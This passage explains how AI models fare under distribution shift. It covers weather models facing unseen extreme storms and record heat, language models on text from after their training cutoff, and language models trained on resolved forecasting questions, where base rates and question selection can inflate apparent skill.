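A warmer climate may also bring storms stronger than any in the record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of FourCastNet to see how an AI model would handle such a storm. One was trained on all the data, and another on data without any tropical cyclones (which include hurricanes and typhoons) of Category 3 or above, on a scale of 1 to 5. A third, the control, was trained on data that included those storms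 but had the same amount removed, a quarter of the total. The researchers then tested all three on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day. The full and control versions forecast this fairly well, though about a day late. Almost all of their forecasts reached a central pressure below 970 hectopascals (hPa), which corresponds to Category 5 in these data (lower pressure means a stronger storm). The version trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then strengthen slowly, with pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. The lowest tropical pressure in its training data was 988 hPa. This version did the same for the other Category 5 storms. Even when a forecast began with a storm stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, it predicted that the storm would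 weaken.

The usual scores did not reveal this failure. All three versions were about equally accurate for global weather, for weaker storms and for the paths of the strongest ones. Cyclones take up only about 0.5% of the grid points in global simulations (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*). If a model's squared error at those points were average and then doubled, its global score would worsen by only about 0.5%.

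Sun and colleagues also trained versions with strong tropical cyclones removed from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions did much better on strong cyclones in that basin than the version trained without any. For three of the 13 Category 5 storms tested in the western Pacific, the version without strong cyclones from that basin did about as well as the full model. Training on strong cyclones in one basin therefore helped in another, but training on intense storms outside the tropics did not, even though their pressure was just as low. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapor condenses.

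### Record heat

Records are a less artificial test of the same ability. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) examined 162,751 heat records from 2020, counting each grid point and time separately. A heat record was any temperature above the local maximum for that month from 1979 to 2017. GraphCast and another AI model were more accurate than ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on ordinary days, but less accurate for heat, cold and wind records. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts had a ceiling near the highest value in the training data.

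Wessel, Spuler and colleagues object that this comparison is unfair in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026). Training on squared error teaches a model to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If 36°C and 40°C are equally likely, the forecast that minimizes squared error is 38°C, which will be too low whenever the record is broken. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome, so it sometimes predicts record heat.

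They instead compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes, for land temperatures in 2022. In forecasts of record heat three days ahead, two AI ensembles had Brier skill scores of 24% and 21% relative to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39 to 45% of the records were above every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 21% for the AI ensembles. At three days, records happened 48% more often than the physics-based ensemble predicted, while the AI ensembles predicted their frequency almost correctly.

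This is good evidence that the best AI models now outperform the physics-based ensemble on heat, even for records. It does not undermine the result on missing hurricanes, because Sun and colleagues trained every version of FourCastNet in the same way and changed only the data. A local heat record is also an easier test than an unseen kind of storm, because a temperature that breaks the record in one city may be common in a warmer one, and the training data covers both. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because the rainfall resembled past extremes in other regions.

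### Operational hurricane forecasts

AI models have forecast real hurricanes very well. The 2025 Atlantic season had three Category 5 hurricanes (CIRA, *New Publication*, 2026), and Google DeepMind's model had the lowest error for storm tracks that season (Michigan Public, 2025). The US National Hurricane Center used the model as guidance. Through September 6 of the 2026 season, the model's track forecasts were again more accurate than those of the other publicly available models and the center itself (Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026).

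In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system and test it on storms from 2023 to 2025. In 2023 and 2024, its average track error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Its three-day wind speed forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialized US hurricane model.

Track forecasts are a weak test of whether a model can extrapolate, because the large-scale winds that steer a hurricane are not rare. FourCastNet predicted the tracks of Category 5 storms equally well whether or not its training data included strong storms. Intensity is a harder test, and Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's AI model was excellent on tracks in 2025 but had essentially no skill on intensity.

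Google DeepMind's system forecasts cyclone intensity well partly because of how it was trained. Alet and colleagues added a database of nearly 5,000 past cyclones, with their measured wind speeds, to the usual weather data. Before each test year, they retrained the model on everything up to the end of the previous year. Its success shows that an AI model can forecast extreme storms when it has many recent examples. This is compatible with the result from Sun and colleagues, who tested what happens when a model has no such examples.

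Forecast winds can also be too weak because of faults in the training data. ERA5, for example, underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. Chalumeau and colleagues tested a related Google DeepMind model that was further trained on ECMWF's operational data but not on the cyclone database. It gave better probabilities for storm locations than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared from 2025, but its peak winds were still too weak.

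### Why weather is a milder case

The laws that govern the atmosphere will be the same in 2049 as they were in 1955. A warmer climate changes how often different states of the atmosphere occur, but it has much less effect on what follows from a given state. Most of the change is therefore in the inputs, with some concept drift where the inputs leave out something important, such as sea ice. A change in inputs did not harm the clinic model in the first section because it had the right probability for every kind of patient, but a weather model may be wrong about conditions that are rare or missing in its training data.

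The atmosphere also doesn't respond to forecasts, whereas investors can erase a published pattern by trading on it and doctors can prevent the illness that a model predicts. Forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, so a new bias in ordinary weather can show up quickly. Scientists can use known physics to simulate a warmer climate with some confidence, but no comparable equations describe how investors or lenders will behave under conditions that have never occurred.

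### Reducing the pull of the training climate

One remedy is to constrain the forecast to stay in the new climate. *WIND* (2026) started an AI model from a warmer and wetter atmosphere and enforced the new global averages at every step. This kept the simulation warm, while AI models without such a constraint tend to drift back towards their training climate. The averages have to come from outside the model, as the mortgage analysts had to supply their own scenarios for house prices.

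Another approach is to keep correcting the model as new observations arrive. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, trained Aurora, a large model, on 1959 to 1968 only, then ran it through the weather of 1969 to 2022. The unchanged model's surface temperature errors tended to be larger when temperatures had moved further from those of the 1960s. The researchers then added small corrections, updated after each forecast using only past weather. In six-hour forecasts, the corrections reduced the mean squared error by 59% for the height of a mid-level pressure surface, 9% for temperature about 1.5 km up and less than 1% for one component of the wind at that level. Some of the improvement comes from fixing persistent local errors that would exist in any climate, so these figures don't measure the effect of warming alone.

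Neither method supplies examples of storms that have never happened. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, create such storms by slightly changing the starting conditions of real ones. The real Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. Their altered version turned west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and reached a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest using these storms as training data, though their value would depend on how realistic the model that generates them is in such extreme conditions.

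## Language models on text written after their training data

A language model is also trained on outcomes. It learns to predict the next word in a text, and the outcome is the word that comes next. (Most models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The model learns how common each word is in text from its training period, and how the preceding words change the odds. It learns facts in the same way. A model that gives a high probability to one name after "the president of Brazil" has in effect learned who held the office during that period.

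The usual score for these predictions is perplexity. Researchers take the probability p that the model gave to each word that actually appeared, and calculate

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that gives each word in a text a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20 on that text. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. Suppose that during the training period one politician's name follows a job title 95% of the time and a rival's name follows it 5% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies has a perplexity of 1.2 at that point in the sentence. If the rival takes over the job and the two frequencies swap, the model's perplexity there rises to 17.

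### A model two years out of date

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on three collections of real text. For each collection, they trained a model on articles published up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. A control model had the same design and amount of training data, but some of its data came from the test period.

| Test text | Control's data from the test period | Control's perplexity | Older model's perplexity | Increase |
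|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 6.3% | 21.1 | 22.5 | 6% |
| Larger news collection | 34.8% | 18.4 | 21.3 | 16% |
| Scientific abstracts | 14.5% | 21.4 | 23.1 | 8% |

Compared with the control, the older model did worse and worse over the two test years. The control is necessary because the articles from some months are harder for any model to predict. The gap between the two models was largest where the control had seen the most recent text, so its size depends on the control as well as on how fast the language changed.

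The older model's predictions got worse fastest for proper nouns and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. It did badly on the names of people whose positions had changed, such as Bolsonaro and Pompeo. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words, such as "Novichok", that were frequent in the test articles but absent or much rarer in the training data. The older model's perplexity on these words was 110.

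New words explain only part of the decline. These 287 words made up about 0.7% of the news test text. Even if the control had predicted all of them with certainty, they would account for only about half of the overall increase. The rest must come from less frequent new words and from familiar words that had become more or less common or had begun to appear in different contexts.

Increasing the number of parameters by 60% lowered perplexity by 5.5% but did not slow the growth of the gap between the model and the control. By late 2019, the smaller control outperformed the larger model trained on older data.

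Continuing to train the older model on new articles as they came out helped more. On scientific abstracts, this lowered its perplexity from 23.1 to 21.0, slightly better than the control. On news it helped much less, and the model got worse at predicting older text. The control did not receive these updates, so the comparison on abstracts somewhat favors the updated model.

### Text from neighboring years

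Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, extended the comparison to many pairs of years. They used three large collections of web text that developers use to train language models. All three start in 2013, and they end in 2022, 2024 and 2025. For each collection, the researchers trained a separate small model on each year and tested it on the other years. They measured

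excess loss = loss of the model from year s on text from year t − loss of the model from year t on the same text

where loss is the logarithm of perplexity. The excess loss was smallest for neighboring years and grew steadily with distance. It also grew faster when a model was older than the text than when it was newer. One likely reason is that people keep writing about past events, so a model trained on later text still learns about earlier years, whereas text from 2015 cannot mention what happened in 2020. A model in use always faces the harder direction.

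Some of this shift comes from how the text was collected. All three collections come from copies of the web made by the organization Common Crawl. It widened its coverage in 2017, and the number of websites in the collections doubled or tripled. AI-written text also became more common after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but most of the trends began long before that.

In the same paper, Thomas and colleagues argue that developers should account for dates when testing models. A benchmark usually reports one average over questions from many years. The researchers tested 19 open-source models on 12 datasets, including medical questions, patents, court cases and software vulnerabilities, and grouped the questions by date. They then tried to predict each model's score on the next period's questions. Using the latest year's score instead of the average of all earlier years reduced the typical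 error by about a third. With monthly scores, the reduction was about a fifth, and methods that also accounted for trends did even better.

The latest score, like the previous year's default rate for mortgages, is a simple reference that is hard to beat. Its advantage is smaller for choosing between models. With yearly data, methods that used dates roughly halved the share of choices that lost more than two percentage points of accuracy. With monthly data, relying on the latest score did not improve the choice, because much of the error was common to all the models and did not affect their ranking. Similarly, the hospital models' rankings held up better than their probabilities.

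Most of the questions in these datasets date from before the models' training data ended, so the results are good evidence that old test scores become outdated, but weaker evidence of how models handle events after their training.

### The break at the cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the stated date of its latest training data. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) used language models to compress text from each month between January 2017 and November 2023, to see whether compression changed abruptly at the cutoff. A word the model gives probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions produce smaller files.

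Two generations of Meta's LLaMA models did about equally well on BBC news published up to the start of 2020. The first generation, whose data came mostly from 2017 to 2020, did sharply worse on later news. The second generation's performance stayed level until its cutoff in September 2022, then also declined. The decline was more gradual on Wikipedia. The largest first-generation model compressed Wikipedia pages to an average of 3.6% of their original size for 2017 to 2022 and 4.7% for 2023. Ordinary compression software compressed the 2023 pages slightly more than the earlier ones, so the text had not become more complicated.

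Scientific papers showed no such break, perhaps because academic writing changes slowly. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Your LLM Outdated?* that new papers even became much easier for models to predict around March 2024, and suggest that researchers had begun to write more like ChatGPT. They also found hardly any decline on Wikipedia, but 98% of the entries they sampled were about historical subjects, compared with 8% of BBC articles. Li and colleagues had instead followed 500 Wikipedia pages as editors updated them.

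### Why the cutoff is not one date

Developers usually announce a single cutoff, but a model's knowledge of a given source may stop earlier. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023. For each model, they found the month whose versions had the lowest perplexity and called that month the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. RedPajama was trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its effective cutoff was in 2019.

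Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. New copies of the web contain a lot of old text, including outdated copies of Wikipedia pages on other sites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software often misses copies that differ slightly. As a result, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Models trained on another collection, the Pile, matched their stated date well because its creators had deliberately included the latest copy of Wikipedia three times.

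This method requires the probabilities a model gives to each word, which many companies do not reveal. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about events reported in the news between 2021 and 2025. They chose questions that nobody could reliably have answered beforehand, such as the date of an actor's death. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators. An algorithm then searched the scores, ordered by date, for abrupt changes in the average.

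Many models had more than one such point. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, had an average score of 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had only one such point, in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff. The cutoff stated in the model's own output was September 2021. Refusals make the scores harder to interpret, because developers may train a model to decline questions about recent events even if its training data included some information about them.

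Pęzik and colleagues suggest that partial cutoffs correspond to different stages of training. That may be true of some models, but at least 13 of the 35 they tested, from nine companies, had a break in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a stage of training in the same month. The questions may have become harder then, or the web may have contained less text about later events when the companies collected their data. Harder questions cannot fully explain the break, since xAI's Grok-4 had none until November 2024.

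When a model's training cutoff is uncertain, a user may rely on information that is older than the declared date suggests, and a researcher may test the model on events that its training data covered. GPT-3.5 had a declared cutoff of September 2021 but a second break in April 2022, which suggests that its training data included some events in between. A researcher running a financial backtest on those months could have mistaken memory for forecasting skill.

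### Models trained only on text from before a date

Some researchers control the cutoff by training models from scratch on text published before a chosen date. They can then test the models on later events, discoveries and inventions without having given them the answers. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on English text from before 1931. They ask whether such models could anticipate later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935.

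The researchers also tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could learn to program from a few examples in the prompt. The models solved only very simple problems. In one case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing the plus sign to a minus sign. A modern model might remember the solution to such a problem, but talkie's training data came from before digital computers.

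To measure how much the old data hurt performance, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on web text with the same design and computing budget. Talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from errors in scanned text. In a separate experiment, models trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages.

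They then measured how well talkie predicted short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The descriptions became harder to predict after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and the difficulty then leveled off. A description can be hard to predict because it contains an unfamiliar name or technical term, even if the kind of event is common, so this result does not show that the model assigned a low probability to the events themselves.

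*Lüshi-1840* (2026), which introduces a model of classical Chinese with a training cutoff of 1840, handles part of this problem by dividing the model's surprise at a text by a modern model's surprise at the same text. The test texts are histories that cover years before and after 1840. All were compiled after 1840, so the training data cannot contain them. Using similar texts for both periods makes it less likely that a change in writing style will look like a cutoff.

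Even with these precautions, later information can get into the training data. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on books and other texts from 1700 to 1913. One version gave correct information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because its training data included a series of volumes that the library had dated by the year the series began. Talkie also had information about the division of Germany after the Second World War.

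Luo and colleagues looked for such leaks by asking several historical models about events before and after their cutoffs. No model gave both the correct year and further correct details for more than 0.1% of later events. But the TypewriterLM version with the most complete answers did so for only 6.2% of events before its cutoff, and talkie for 34.5%. A model that recalls so few events from before its cutoff may also fail to recall later events that leaked into its training data, so a low rate of correct answers about later events is weak evidence that nothing leaked.

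Models with recent cutoffs have much more text to learn from. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of web text from before a given date. They come close to Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B, which have no such restriction, in language comprehension and common-sense reasoning. Those two are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so a test with a strict cutoff still requires a less capable model.

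### Missing facts and outdated expectations

An out-of-date model may lack a fact, such as the name of a new minister, or have a wrong expectation, for example about how often ministers resign. Retrieval, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, can supply the fact but may not correct the expectation, even if the documents contain the evidence to do so.

There is good evidence that retrieval helps with missing facts. When Lazaridou and colleagues asked models who held various government posts in 2019, accuracy was substantially lower for models whose training data ended earlier. But when they gave models a news article from 2009 and asked questions about it, a model trained on data up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained on data up to the end of 2009. The effect was similar for new words. The older model's perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared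 in an article and 76 the second time, provided the first appearance was still in the text available to the model.

Retrieval works only if a person or the system recognizes that a question needs it. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per deciliter in factory workers required action. The model answered using higher American thresholds and did not mention that the European Union had made this level its limit in February 2024. The model may have confused jurisdictions as well as dates, but nothing in its answer would have prompted the user to check.

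Expectations are harder to update, because the same facts can support different conclusions. Suppose a central bank changed interest rates at 10% of its meetings during a model's training period, and has changed them at each of the last five. Retrieval can supply all five decisions. A forecaster who gives the old rate the weight of 100 past meetings would estimate a 14% chance of a change at the next meeting, or (10 + 5)/(100 + 5). One who thinks a new regime has begun, and gives the old rate the weight of only two meetings, would estimate 74%, or (0.2 + 5)/(2 + 5).

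Luo and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's expectations can affect its performance even when it isn't missing any facts. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Removing the questions that required knowledge from after 1800 hardly changed the scores. They then had a language model rewrite some of the remaining questions in older prose and settings, so that someone baking cookies might instead bake biscuits at the hearth. Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%, while TypewriterLM, a historical model, rose from 36% to 40%. The rewritten questions were not simply harder, because TypewriterLM did better on them. But the result mostly concerns language and customs, and the change covers two centuries.

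Thomas and colleagues report a decline over a shorter period. They gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 a paragraph from a scientific paper with its citations hidden, along with the titles and abstracts of the papers it might cite. Both versions matched citations less accurately for more recent papers, although the prompt contained the information they needed. The models may have had outdated expectations about what researchers cite, but the decline could also be due to longer reference lists, which give a model more papers to choose from, or to the models remembering older papers better.

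Further training on newer text may not fully correct the problem either. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models of pre-1918 Polish, cites a 2022 study of eight language tasks in which such training recovered only part of the performance lost to the time gap.

None of these experiments measured what a model expects to happen in the world, such as how often governments fall or central banks raise interest rates. To measure that, researchers have to ask models for probabilities and compare them with what happens.

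## Language models trained to forecast on resolved questions

Some developers train language models on the outcomes of real events. They ask the model for a probability on a question such as "Will the central bank cut interest rates before July?" and reward it according to the actual answer. The base rate is the share of questions that resolve yes, which is well below half in most question sets. A model that learns this rate makes better forecasts, but the improvement can look like a better understanding of world events.

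### The training loop

The developers know the answers to the training questions, but the model does not, because the events happened after its original training data ended. For each question, the developers:

1. Choose a forecast date before the question resolved, and give the model news from before that date.
2. Have the model reason in writing and state a probability, usually four to eight times.
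3. Reward each answer, typically with the negative of its Brier score. A forecast of 30% earns −0.09 if the answer is no and −0.49 if it is yes.
4. Adjust the model so that text which earned more than the average for that question becomes more likely.

This is a form of reinforcement learning. The model gets no feedback on which evidence mattered, but because the Brier score is proper, it gets the highest reward on average by reporting its actual probability estimates.

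Suppose a model gives the answers 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% to each of many questions, and 20% of the questions resolve yes. On average, the answer of 20% earns 0.035 more than the mean of the four, and the answer of 50% earns 0.055 less. Training therefore makes low answers more likely, whatever the news articles contain. The size of the possible gain follows from an exact identity:

Brier score = (average forecast − yes-rate)² + variance of (forecast − outcome)

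If the forecasts average 40% and the yes-rate is 20%, the first term is 0.04. A model can remove this term without distinguishing one question from another. It can also reduce the second term by making overconfident forecasts less extreme, which also moves them towards the yes-rate.

These gains should come early in training. Low forecasts score better on most questions, so the adjustments toward them add up quickly. Learning how to weigh a particular kind of evidence should be slower, because it matters on far fewer questions and chance in individual outcomes obscures its effect. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since the studies described below do not report how the average forecast changed during training.

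### Training on 10,000 Polymarket questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random forecast date and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model saw the questions in chronological order and went through them only once, because repeated passes caused severe overfitting. They tested it on 1,265 questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved.

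| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| With about 100,000 generated questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

To calculate the calibration error, Turtel and colleagues sorted the forecasts into ten equal groups from lowest to highest and averaged the absolute gaps between each group's mean forecast and its share of yes answers. Training improved both measures, and the best version was significantly more accurate than o1. But the market's score was better by 0.039, which is more than the improvement from training.

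Turtel and colleagues do not report what share of the test questions resolved to yes. About 27% of Polymarket outcomes do. If the test questions had the same rate, a forecast of 27% for every question would have scored 0.197, better than the untrained model and close to the best trained one.

The calibration error limits how much of the gain could have come from moving the average forecast closer to the yes-rate. A model's average forecast can differ from the yes-rate by no more than its calibration error, because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. The untrained model's average was therefore at most 8.9 percentage points off. Correcting it would have improved the Brier score by at most 0.089², or 0.008, about a third of the total gain of 0.025. The rest must come from less extreme forecasts, from combining seven forecasts, or from better use of the headlines. The published scores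 do not show how much each contributed.

One version of the training pushed forecasts too far towards the more common outcome. The standard algorithm divides the rewards for each question by their spread. Suppose a model gives two answers, 0% and 20%, to questions that resolve yes 20% of the time. Without the division, 0% scores slightly better on questions that resolve no and much worse on those that resolve yes, so training correctly favors 20%. With the division, the better answer always counts as +1 and the worse as −1. Because 0% is the better answer on four questions out of five, training pushes the model towards 0%.

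Turtel and colleagues give a similar explanation for the overconfidence they observed. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it.

They also simulated bets against the market price. The best model from the table made $52 on bets costing $433, mainly on questions the market priced at 40 to 60%. Since the price already reflects what traders know about base rates, this suggests the model had some information of its own. However, every model they tried made a profit, including the untrained one. The recorded prices may have been easy to beat, or No shares may have been underpriced throughout the test period. Comparing the models with a strategy of always buying No would help to settle this.

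A follow-up, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), used 5,120 questions generated from news and a logarithmic reward. The training forecasts were dated from July 2024 to January 2025, and the test forecasts from February 2025 onwards. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and the calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104.

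This gain is much larger, but base rates could also explain more of it. The untrained model was barely better than forecasting 50% on every question. Its average forecast could have been up to 21.8 points off, and correcting that would account for as much as 0.047 of the 0.068 gain. If 23% of the test questions resolved yes, a forecaster who knew only that rate would have matched the trained model.

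### Mantic's model and the 18.8% forecast

One result comes with a base-rate comparison. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, describes how Mantic trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date. Before training, Mantic's research agents collected information for each question. The model then described several scenarios for when the event might happen, and a tool converted them into the probability that it would happen before the deadline.

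Mantic tested the model on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025, using this score:

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to the actual outcome)

A forecast of 50% scores 0, and a correct forecast made with certainty scores 100. In the previous quarter's tournament, 18.8% of equivalent questions resolved yes. A forecaster who gives 18.8% to every question earns 70 points for each question that resolves no and loses 141 for each that resolves yes. Over the whole test, this strategy averaged 22.3 points per question.

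Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models. Its margin over the constant forecast of the yes-rate rose 44%, from 16.3 to 23.5 points, so the model had clear skill both before and after training.

Subtracting the same 22.3 from both scores leaves their difference unchanged, so the comparison cannot show where the additional 7.2 points came from. The computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, counts 25 yes answers among the tournament's 113 questions, or 22%. At that rate, forecasting 37% for every question would score about 7 points less than forecasting 22%. If the untrained model's forecasts were too high by a similar amount, lowering them could explain most of the gain.

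Mantic's results give some evidence against this. The model gained only 3 points when Mantic trained it without the research and the scenario tool. A model can learn the yes-rate without any research, so if that were all it learned, the versions trained with and without them should have gained about the same. The evidence is weak because the two versions may have started with different average forecasts.

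The test also does not show how the model would do in a new period. The training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, which includes the test quarter and the six months after it. The test questions were new to the model, but it had already learned from outcomes in the same months. The research attached to a training question from the autumn could also mention what had happened in June. The models Mantic used for comparison had no such advantage, because their training data ended before the tournament began.

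The yes-rate also barely changed between the two quarters, from 18.8% to 22%. If a third of the questions had resolved yes, the constant forecast would have scored about zero. At 40%, it would have scored −14, worse than forecasting 50% on every question.

### Who chooses the questions

The share of questions that resolve yes differs a lot between question sets. Murphy studied questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that combines questions from forecasting sites with questions generated from databases. Of 200 questions from the forecasting sites, 12% resolved yes. A forecast of 12% for all of them would have a Brier score of 0.106, far better than any score in the Polymarket table above, including the market's, because so few resolved yes.

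Li, Li and Cong (2026) used a sample of 3,000 Polymarket questions in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* The scores they report for the base rate imply that the answer was yes for about 37% of the questions that resolved by the end of 2024 and about 31% of those that resolved from the end of June 2025.

| Question set | Yes-rate | Brier score of forecasting that rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, all forecasting sites, late 2025 | 12% | 0.106 |
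| ForecastBench, Polymarket only, late 2025 | 11% | 0.098 |
| Metaculus tournament, first quarter of 2025 | 18.8% | 0.153 |
| Metaculus tournament, second quarter of 2025 | 22% | 0.172 |
| Polymarket sample, up to the end of 2024 | about 37% | 0.233 |
| Polymarket sample, from the end of June 2025 | about 31% | 0.215 |

Two samples from the same site thus had yes-rates of 11% and about 31%. A model that learned the rate in one sample and applied it to the other would have a Brier score about 0.04 worse, a larger difference than Turtel and colleagues gained from training in 2025. Selecting questions differently can change the yes-rate this much even if nothing in the world has changed.

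In all of these sets, however, fewer than half of the questions resolved yes. If a model learns from one set to expect fewer events than the headlines suggest, that correction also applies to the others, although its size is specific to that set.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* how selection can skew yes-rates. Researchers need known answers, so they usually take questions that have already resolved. A question such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can have resolved by 2024 only if the answer is yes. In one widely used dataset, at least 3.8% of questions had resolved early in this way. In another, at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew when they had resolved.

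A model trained on such questions could learn that events with distant deadlines usually happen. Turtel and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2025 test by using only questions that were originally due to close by the time they built the dataset. They applied this rule only to the test questions, so a larger share of the training questions may have resolved yes.

Questions generated from news articles have a similar bias, because newspapers report what happened much more often than what did not. Paleka and colleagues quote a question that nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Some researchers add altered versions of such questions that resolve the other way, but simple classifiers still answered more than 80% of the questions in one such dataset correctly, apparently from clues in the wording.

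Even when the yes-rate for a whole set is fair, some types of question may resolve yes far more often than others. ForecastBench's database questions follow fixed templates. In Murphy's sample, none of the 20 questions on whether someone would develop a vaccine for a given disease resolved yes, while all five on whether a swimmer would still hold a world record did. Forecasting each template's usual rate gave a Brier score of 0.174. Because 35% of the questions resolved yes, forecasting a single rate for all of them would have scored 0.228. A forecaster who knows only the type of question would therefore have a reported skill of about 24% relative to that single rate, as with the two islands in the first section.

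### How far models beat the yes-rate

Li and colleagues measured how much language models improve on the yes-rate using only what they learned in training. They gave six models the Polymarket questions without news articles, market prices or any other context. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Forecasting the yes-rate of those questions every time scores about 0.216, so the models beat it by 0.024 to 0.033. Of two older Qwen models, the larger did about as well as the yes-rate and the smaller did worse.

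The reference is slightly too strict, since nobody knows a period's yes-rate until it is over. Some of the events also fell within the training data of the newer Claude models, which could have improved their scores. This probably had little effect, because the best score came from Claude Opus 4.1, which had the earliest training cutoff of the Claude models, March 2025.

The four Claude models also made more similar errors on these later questions than on questions from before 2025. The average correlation between two models' squared errors rose from 0.53 to 0.75. Li and colleagues suggest that the models fall back on similar base-rate guesses when they know nothing about an event.

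Search helps a model do better. Murphy gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro search tools and had it keep a running summary of the evidence, without training it on outcomes. Murphy compared this system with a reference that used the market price where there was one and the template's usual rate elsewhere. On the database questions, the system's Brier score was 0.139, against 0.174 for the reference. On questions with a market price, the system also received that price, and its advantage over the reference was not statistically significant.

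### When one event decides many answers

A large number of questions can contain little information about how often events happen if many of the answers depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system forecasting US politics in 2025 from September 2024, when many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under both results and averages them, but one who wants to finish first in a ranking does better by picking a winner and forecasting as if that result were certain.

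For example, suppose two candidates are equally likely to win an election, and 100 questions ask about policies that each have a 90% chance of happening if the first candidate wins and a 10% chance if the second does. The honest forecast is 50% for every policy, which scores 0.25 whoever wins. A forecaster who says 90% for every policy scores 0.09 if the first candidate wins and 0.73 if the second does, for an average of 0.41. The gamble is much worse on average, but if several forecasters gamble in different directions, one of them will probably rank first.

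Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models gamble like this. But training on resolved questions can have the same effect without gambling. If the first candidate won, about 90 of the 100 training questions resolve yes, and the reward favors forecasts near 90%. Because all 100 outcomes come from one election, adding more questions from the same period reveals little about how often the other result would have occurred, as with mortgages issued during a single housing boom.

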